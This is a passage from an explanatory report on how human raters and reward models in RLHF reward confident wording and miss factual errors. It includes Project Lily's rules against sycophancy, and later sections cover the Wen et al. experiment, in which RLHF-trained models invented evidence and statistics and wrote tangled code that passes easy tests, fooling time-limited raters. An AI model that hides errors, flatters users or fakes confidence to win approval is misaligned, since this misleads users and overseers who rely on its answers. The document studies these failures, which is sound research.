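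The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released that week. It tests whether answers accurately reflect the material in the prompt and are detailed enough to be useful. Like the closed-domain tasks in the InstructGPT paper, it wouldn't show whether Gemini had learned to give a wrong heating value for coke from memory.

Complaints about time pressure continued in September 2025, when the *Guardian* interviewed people who rated Google's AI. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* repeats one woman's account of feeling pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone sitting in a car after the diagnosis and searching for the text she was editing. GlobalLogic had hired thousands of raters in the United States, at $16 to $21 an hour. A single account can't show how many of them worked under the same pressure, or how many errors they missed because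 of it.

### Project Lily: tone, flattery and missing sources

OpenAI's more recent instructions focus on how ChatGPT addresses its users. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology publication 404 Media that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. According to internal documents, their work was meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human. Sycophancy had become a serious problem for OpenAI with GPT-4o, an earlier model that is now the subject of several lawsuits.

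Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, describes the procedure. A contractor reads the prompt, summarizes in a sentence what the user wants, and compares four replies. The contractor must identify at least three ways the replies meet or fall short of the behaviour OpenAI expects. The contractor then scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and explains the choice in writing.

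The written explanation gives more information than a plain comparison, which records only the winner. If a reply got a 3, OpenAI could see whether the reason was a false claim or too many emojis. It could use the explanations to train a model to score accuracy and style separately, or discard them and keep only the number. The reports on Project Lily don't show which it did.

Many of the criteria concern style. OpenAI wanted fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that contractors also checked for a patronizing tone and whether the reply answered the question. ChatGPT was allowed to say it had found some information, but not to begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or tell a user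 that it knew what an experience was like.

The rule about humanlike claims also improves accuracy slightly. ChatGPT is not a chef, so a reply that begins "as a chef" contains a false statement. Raters can spot this error without looking anything up, so it is much easier to remove through training than a wrong figure for coke.

Sycophancy is harder to judge, because it includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. Any rater can see that "What a brilliant question!" is flattery. But if a user wrongly insists that coke yields 28.0 million British thermal units per short ton and ChatGPT agrees, the reply looks like a helpful confirmation to a rater who doesn't know the correct figure. That rater could reward it while conscientiously following the rule against flattery.

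Contractors on Project Lily flagged obvious mistakes but did not otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware. The site infers that at least one other team probably did. Punto Informatico reports that the Lily contractors paid closer attention to medical, legal and financial replies that lacked sources. The two accounts are compatible, because a rater can notice that a source is missing without knowing whether the claim is true. Checking whether a source supports the claim takes longer, and a model that learns to add sources won't necessarily choose good ones.

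Neither protection would cover the coke question, since it isn't medical, legal or financial and 28.0 isn't an obvious mistake. A clear, polite reply with that figure might well score 6 or 7. That score wouldn't matter much if another team checked the fact and OpenAI gave that team's verdict more weight. If OpenAI had no such check, or combined the scores in a way that let good style make up for a false claim, the reply would still look like an ideal answer.

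One contractor said the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. The same reply might therefore get different scores in different months. Tracing a habit of ChatGPT's to a rule would require knowing which version of the guidelines raters were using when they scored the relevant replies.

### Raters who don't follow the instructions

Some raters don't do the work as instructed. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said colleagues had been fired for using AI to do their ratings. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this.

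An AI tool that a contractor uses to rate a model may well share that model's gaps. If a contractor relies on a chatbot to confirm that 28.0 is right, OpenAI gets a human rating with no independent check. Auditors look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, so finishing too quickly can arouse suspicion on OpenAI's projects, whereas Stackhouse complained that Google's raters got into trouble for being slow. A contractor who works fast without AI may not have checked anything either.

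A fourth contractor, who had rated answers for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, from International Business Times Australia, prints a fuller quotation in which the contractor doubts that this makes much difference, because hundreds of other people rate answers too.

A rough calculation supports that doubt, at least for popular kinds of prompt. If honest raters pick the better answer 80% of the time and one rater in twenty deliberately picks the worse one every time, the better answer still wins 76% of comparisons. Its lead in the reward model's scores falls from 1.39 to 1.15 points. An error that most honest raters miss does more harm than such a saboteur, though a saboteur could do more damage on an unusual subject that only a few people rate.

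### What the companies do with the ratings

Google gave broadly the same defence each time reporters asked about its raters. In 2023, it told Bloomberg that it had refined its testing, training and feedback over years to emphasize factuality and reduce bias. It said raters used a sliding scale so it could get more precise feedback "to improve these models". It also said the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were by no means its only way of promoting accuracy.

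In 2024, Google told Engadget that raters worked on many products and commented on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, helped it measure how well its systems worked. Google gave the *Guardian* much the same answer in 2025 and described the raters as a source of external feedback.

Because of the word "directly", Google's statement would be true whether it used the ratings for ordinary RLHF or only to test finished models. In ordinary RLHF, a rating affects the assistant only indirectly, through the reward model. The 2023 reply suggests that the ratings had some influence on training, while the later replies mention only measurement.

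Ratings can affect a model even if the developer uses them only for measurement. For example, they helped OpenAI decide how long to train InstructGPT's supervised models. If Google compared two versions of Gemini and released the one with higher ratings, raters who overlooked false claims could have led it to release the less accurate version. Whether this happened depends on what else Google measured, since a good separate test of accuracy might have prevented it.

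OpenAI gave a shorter public explanation. After the first article on Project Lily appeared, it directed 404 Media to a page on its website where it states that humans may review content to "improve model performance". This confirms the purpose of the reviews, but not whether OpenAI uses the scores to train a reward model, select examples for supervised training, or choose between versions of ChatGPT.

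The documents show that the companies asked some raters for only limited fact-checking, but not that this made the models less accurate. Other raters or automatic tests may have caught the errors, and none of the reports on Bard, Gemini or Project Lily gives a hallucination rate that would link these instructions to the finished models.

Outsiders couldn't isolate the effect of the December 2024 change to Gemini's rules by comparing error rates before and after it, because Google also previewed Gemini 2.0 that month. Google could make a more informative comparison by using its own records to count how often raters preferred a false answer under each rule, on specialist questions with known answers. This would measure the rule's effect on the ratings, but not on Gemini itself.

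## Confident wording: experiments on raters and reward models

Rating instructions and interviews can't show how many false claims raters miss. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) by having crowdworkers look for errors in model answers, then checking a sample themselves. The crowdworkers flagged far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for confidently worded answers.

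### What an overall score captures

In the first of two experiments, raters judged 900 texts. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets that supplied the prompts. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of raters marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false claims, refusals and repetition. Another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. This took 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

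The researchers then used Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors and drops the ones that add little to the prediction. Six kinds of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, much more than false claims or misrepresentations of the request did. An honest "I don't know" to the question about the heating value of coke might well count as a refusal, so it could score lower than a false figure. The four kinds of error that the regression dropped each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the regression provides little evidence about their effect.

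The low weight for false claims could mean that raters didn't care about them or didn't notice them. It may also be partly due to noise, since unreliable labels shrink a regression weight. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors.

Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt as an attention check. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them than in other answers, although the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and that this affects how they judge each type of error.

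When raters looked for errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely than those of raters who only scored quality. A developer could therefore change its preference data by adding an error checklist before the overall rating, without changing its definition of a good answer.

### Errors in assertive answers

In the second experiment, the researchers added instructions to the prompts. One was to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. The other two were to use simple language, as if for a child, and to use technical language. Raters saw the answers but not these instructions. The experiment used 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations.

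Changing an answer's tone might also change how many errors it contains, so the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
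| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in about 25 of every 100 assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found errors in about two. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, where the crowdworkers found the most. Complexity made little difference to how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

The researchers' figures are based on only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly due to chance. They also acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. But the cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

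The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. The rater had to check both answers for several kinds of error in that time, which is about the shortest deadline Google gave Bard's raters.

In the first section's simple reward model, raters catch a fixed share of false answers. These results suggest that the share depends on tone. Dividing the crowdworkers' rates by the researchers' gives a rough detection rate of 9% for assertive answers and 57% for cautious ones. A false answer would then receive an average credit of 0.91 if it sounded assertive and 0.43 if cautious. Both credit figures are probably too low, since some of the crowdworkers' flags may have been false alarms.

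Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity). The researchers can't tell whether assertiveness makes an answer seem better or good answers seem more assertive. The wording of the question may have strengthened the correlation, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and raters are unlikely to call a bad answer persuasive.

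Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, the RLHF model in the experiment, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF, was the least assertive for its quality. The two models differ in many ways besides RLHF, and the researchers recommend repeating the comparison with models built on the same base. Still, Command's results suggest that a model can earn good ratings without sounding so certain.

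### Hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar bias in four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They searched the preferred and rejected texts for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I think it's", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain".

Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, text expressing uncertainty won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text expressing certainty. Raters were therefore biased against expressions of uncertainty but showed no particular preference for expressions of certainty.

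But a plain statement already sounds confident, so a model can learn to sound sure by leaving out its caveats. The researchers showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. When the beginning expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

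The differences in the datasets are small, and they don't prove that hedging lowered an answer's ranking. Hedged answers may have been wrong more often or worse in some other way. Instructions can also lead raters to favor hedged answers, as may have happened when OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility.

The reward model had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities that used 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty 0.82 and replies expressing uncertainty −1.86. If the scores follow the usual formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and uncertain replies means that raters would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time. The preferences in the data were much weaker than that. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight bias in the data, or it may have learned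 from other features of short, uncertain replies.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while models with RLHF expressed certainty more often. The researchers therefore traced the overconfidence to RLHF. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also discusses biases in how pretraining text and demonstrations express uncertainty, so preference data is unlikely to be the only cause.

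Chat models in 2023 were more often correct when they expressed certainty than when they hedged, but those confident answers were still often wrong. Across nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, multiple-choice answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for guessing.

### Calibration before and after RLHF

A model also has a kind of confidence that users don't see, which is the probability it gives to each possible answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but less closely afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites OpenAI's work as evidence that post-training can damage calibration even when accuracy improves. However, GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in the 2023 report, averaging 73.7%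 on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after.

This kind of damage may be easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but that raising a setting called temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes extreme probabilities more moderate. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. In that model, RLHF had mostly exaggerated the differences between probabilities and left much of the information in them intact. According to the paper, more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

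Adjusting temperature doesn't teach a model to express its doubts in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On a set of common-sense questions, two models without preference training gave a fairly wide range of ratings, while the versions trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave ratings near 10.

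To find out why, the researchers tested reward models on pairs of identical answers. They added a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether raters had preferred or rejected the answer. Because the two copies had the same content, answer quality can't explain this preference, though it might in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched.

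### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gives an existing reward model extra training on preference pairs, with a high and a low confidence rating added to each answer. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{preferred}}, \text{high}) - r(y_{\text{preferred}}, \text{low})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{rejected}}, \text{low}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}}, \text{high})\big)$$

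where $r$ is again the reward model's score, with the prompt left out for brevity. The first term teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in preferred answers, and the second to favour low confidence in rejected ones.

The other remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, scores what remains, and adjusts the score:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + 2\,(r - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

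Here $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 has its score adjusted to 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and to 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 is adjusted to 0.1 at 90% confidence and to 0.9 at 10%.

The researchers measured the results with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. The table shows this error, with accuracy in brackets, for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

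| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 (87.3%) | 6.8 (91.1%) | 2.7 (89.8%) | 3.2 (90.6%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 (71.8%) | 17.3 (76.4%) | 12.1 (77.1%) | 4.6 (77.0%) |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 (41.1%) | 42.5 (46.5%) | 39.9 (47.0%) | 34.9 (44.6%) |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 86.1 (12.2%) | 88.4 (11.0%) | 83.9 (11.9%) | 80.3 (10.5%) |

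Both remedies reduced the error on all four tests with little or no loss of accuracy. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the two corrected models scored 8.05 and 7.87, compared with 8.00 for ordinary RLHF.

The table gives less support to the claim that ordinary RLHF damages calibration. This model's calibration error fell on three of the four tests, partly because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues describe a decline in calibration. For Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, the error rose slightly on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

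The corrected models' stated confidence was also still a poor guide to which of their answers were right. AUC measures the chance that a model states more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On CommonsenseQA, AUC was 0.58 with both ordinary RLHF and the adjusted score, even though the calibration error fell from 17.3 to 4.6. The improvement must have come mainly from lower confidence overall. On GSM8K, a calibration error of 80.3 at 10.5% accuracy implies an average stated confidence of about 91%, assuming the model was overconfident throughout.

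The formula for the adjusted score may be part of the problem. Expected reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so a model maximizes it by stating full confidence when its expected score is even slightly above average, and no confidence when it is slightly below. A penalty on the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) would give the highest expected reward for stating the actual probability of being correct.

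### Newer reward models and AI judges

Current reward models still penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a public leaderboard and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. Using questions from four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they compared answers such as "The answer is 24.8" with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

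All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. In the coke question, this bias could lead a reward model to rank a direct "28.0" above a hedged "24.8" even if it would rank the two correctly without the hedge.

The researchers reduced the bias without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, $h$. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as a direction, $p$, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every new answer before scoring it:

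$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Removing the direction made the reward models tend to favour direct wording on questions where they ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged wording where they ranked those answers wrongly. Their average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

A related correction for stated confidence had to be applied more carefully. It raised the correlation between the confidence level one reward model favoured and that model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered the correlation in another model from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, it left the second model's correlation unchanged. Fein and colleagues did not train any assistants with the corrected reward models, so they didn't measure how much the correction would reduce assistants' overconfidence.

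Language models that grade answers, which developers often use in place of human raters, can have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five of these models questions and reference answers, and had them grade answers with and without added expressions of doubt or certainty. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form and 73.7% after the researchers added doubt. For the small Llama 3 model, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo's figure rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%, but in side-by-side comparisons with a plain wrong answer, it too chose the correct answer less often when that answer was hedged.

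In another test, a larger Llama 3 model compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to them. A developer who used such a judge to choose between two assistants could easily pick the worse one because it hedged less. These judges are now old, and larger models were generally less affected, so the problem may be smaller in current ones.

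Human judges did much better in the same study. Nine people, three for each version of the wording, graded 100 answers using reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment had no reference answers and had to look up facts themselves. The two studies used different tasks, but together they suggest that tone influences people most when they can't easily check an answer.

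### When confidence is justified

Preferring a direct answer can be reasonable. If a model has good grounds for answering 24.8 to the coke question, adding "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't help the reader. Confident wording is useful when it reliably accompanies correct answers. The mistake is rewarding it whether or not the answer is right.

A game in the study by Zhou and colleagues supports this view. In each of 50 rounds, players decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answer about a capital city. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look up the answer instead. When the agent expressed certainty only in correct answers and doubt only in wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

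In another version, the agent confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though the agent was perfectly calibrated by then. When the agent instead expressed doubt about five correct answers, players did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. False confidence seems to have done more lasting harm than unnecessary doubt, though each version had only 25 players and a single kind of question.

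Fein and colleagues define an unbiased reward model as one that ranks a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. Such a model gives credit for directness only when the answer is correct. Before the correction, all five reward models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones.

Some penalty for hedging can be useful. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, lowers the reward when a caption contains too many words such as "possibly" and "seems". Otherwise, a model might learn to satisfy an AI judge by hedging everything. The limit is higher for longer captions. Each hedge over the limit cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, so five cut the original reward by about 39%. But the penalty only counts words, so it treats justified and unnecessary hedges the same.

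Telling raters to reward only justified confidence won't help if they can't find out whether the answer is right. Leng and colleagues avoid the need for answer keys by treating preferred answers as good and rejected ones as bad. If a rater preferred a tidy but false 28.0 to an untidy but correct 24.8, their retraining method would teach the reward model to favour high confidence in 28.0 and low confidence in 24.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest swapping some labels in preference data to offset the bias against doubt, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

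## Raters short of time: the experiment of Wen and colleagues

If raters miss certain errors, RLHF could teach a model to make more errors of that kind. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with RLHF and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after. Raters approved of the answers more often after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. A later review of the code casts serious doubt on half of the experiment.

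### Two tasks and three rewards

For the question-answering task, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. At 250 words a minute, the passage alone would take about 15 minutes to read.

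For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. Raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models on demonstrations, Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. They then ran RLHF with three rewards. They trained one of the two reward models for the questions on 8,525 argument ratings from people who had no time limit, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

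The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters worked. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 if it didn't. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

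The raters with time limits judged the results, but their judgments weren't used in training. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers to questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

### Higher approval, same accuracy

The table shows what changed with RLHF. The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after.

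| Task and source of the reward | True accuracy | Raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | little change | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | −1.8 points | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | little change | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

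A rater who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. In the first row, raters did worse than that after RLHF.

The raters made more errors after RLHF even though they put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). The increase was not limited to a few gullible raters, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of them, depending on the reward used in training.

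After RLHF, raters also expressed more confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, but the pay scheme makes this hard to interpret. For programs, a correct verdict at full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1, while "unsure" earned $2. Guessing with full confidence therefore earned $5 on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against treating the ratings as real probabilities. The scheme was the same for both versions of the model, so it doesn't explain why raters did worse after RLHF.

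### How training selects hidden errors

The programming reward shows most clearly how approval can rise without accuracy rising too. A program that passes the easy tests but fails a harder one earns the same reward as a correct program. Training therefore makes both more likely, and makes programs that fail the easy tests less likely. If the model can learn to pass the easy tests but not to solve harder problems, it ends up writing more wrong programs that pass the easy tests and about as many correct programs as before.

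Suppose 35 of 100 programs are correct. At the rates in the table, raters would accept about 19 of the 65 wrong ones before RLHF and about 31 after. A developer who looked only at approval would count the 12 additional acceptances as progress.

In one pair of incorrect programs, the pre-RLHF version passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure let raters find the error easily. The post-RLHF version passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the rater wrote. In general, post-RLHF programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. They also contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

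The wrong answers to questions changed in a similar way. The model invented evidence before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One answer after RLHF, about the economics of academic journals, contained made-up statistics that a rater cited as a reason to agree. The arguments after RLHF also supported one option throughout, whereas an earlier one had defended one option and then shifted to the other. Like an assertive tone, RLHF removed the signs that let a hurried rater reject an answer.

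In the incentive model from the first section, $d$ is the share of false answers that raters catch. If "unsure" counts as a catch, RLHF with the Chatbot Arena reward lowered $d$ from 53% to 30%, and the programming reward lowered it from 70% to 52%. With a credit of 0.4 for a non-answer, a guess at a program would have scored higher on average than a non-answer before RLHF only if it had more than a 15% chance of being right. After RLHF, any guess would have scored higher. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the experiment could not abstain. But $d$ can fall during training, so a developer who measures it beforehand may overestimate how well raters will catch errors later.

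The researchers also tried RLHF with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the increase in wrong answers that raters accepted was much smaller than with the other rewards. On the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on the arguments, which stayed unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". Someone choosing between models by approval could have rejected the more accurate one.

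An automatic check might not have helped. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

### What the model and the reward model could read

The question-answering results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models' input did not include the passages. It contained only the question, the two options and the argument, so the models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

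During training, the model saw only the start of each passage, because the code cut the text to roughly a tenth of its average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to settle the question. This may explain why accuracy on the two-option questions was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

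They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the new model and prompts but shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from restoring the missing text.

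This repeat had no human raters, so it can't show whether the model's remaining mistakes became harder to spot. But even if raters accepted all of them, they would approve wrong answers to 28% of the questions. In the original experiment, the figure was around 35%, since about half of the answers were wrong and raters accepted about 70% of those.

Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that the limits were deliberate, because real raters can't check long texts in a short time. They also said that the people who rated the arguments hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those people had other help, such as automatic checks on quotes, and that the paper never mentions the limits.

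The defence is reasonable for the reward model but not for the model in training. If a model can't find the right answer, it can raise its score only by arguing better, whatever the raters do. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to tasks such as summarizing, where the assistant has the whole text. It is closer to a case where a model that never learned the figure answers the coke question and the rater doesn't look it up. There, the original result may well hold.

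Accuracy on the questions rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct choices, which doesn't fully fit the critique. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model must have found some useful clue, perhaps in the wording of the options.

The programming results are more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain this model, so they can't say how much difference this made. But the reward came from running real tests, and it had the same weakness as the raters' checks, since both relied on a few easy tests.

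### How far the result applies to real assistants

The raters in this experiment probably had better conditions than many commercial raters. For the questions, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour if they worked without a break. The researchers had also dismissed people who did badly in a trial round. Some of Bard's raters earned $14 an hour and had the same three-minute limit on their shortest tasks, and Wen and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's untrained users may spend only a minute. But a company can add specialists, web searches or automatic tests, none of which the raters of the questions had.

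The models are a bigger obstacle to generalizing. Llama 2 7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the assistants people use in 2026. A stronger model gets more answers right, so raters have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors are likely to be harder to find. This experiment can't show which effect is larger. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how much of that incentive shows up in ordinary RLHF and think the reported effects are overstated.

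### Would more time help?

The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem was due to time, because every rater on a task had the same limit. A proper test would give some raters three minutes and others half an hour to judge the same answers.

More time may not be enough if raters lack the right information. The reward model that produced the largest rise in raters' errors was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit but hadn't seen the full passages. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how well people can oversee AI, participants spent a median of seven minutes on each question. The researchers thought this might still be too short, and that the lack of outside sources may also have been a problem. Many successful participants questioned the model until it contradicted itself, a method that would work less well on a model that RLHF has made more consistent.

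Long sessions can tire raters even when each task has a generous time limit. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. On average, they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at the start and 1.7 to 1.9 times in a row by the last batches. For two of the three, runs of five or more identical labels became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. This looks like fatigue, though three people are a small sample and labelling sentiment is simpler than choosing between answers.

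Fatigue would do the most harm if tired raters all used the same shortcuts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress and distress could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this. They propose a way to look for such shifts but haven't yet measured any.

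### Help with finding errors

AI tools could help raters check more in the same time. Wen and colleagues list several that researchers have tried: breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques of an answer, and having models debate each other. They add that most studies of these tools didn't test them on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on models that critique answers did.

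Simple tools could catch some of the errors in this experiment. A program can check instantly whether a quote appears in a passage, which would expose invented quotes but not real ones taken out of context. For code, a tool could generate the large or awkward inputs that raters rarely tried. These harder tests would help most if the developer also used them in the training reward. If raters used them only to judge the finished model, they would catch more faults, but training would still favour programs that pass the easy tests.

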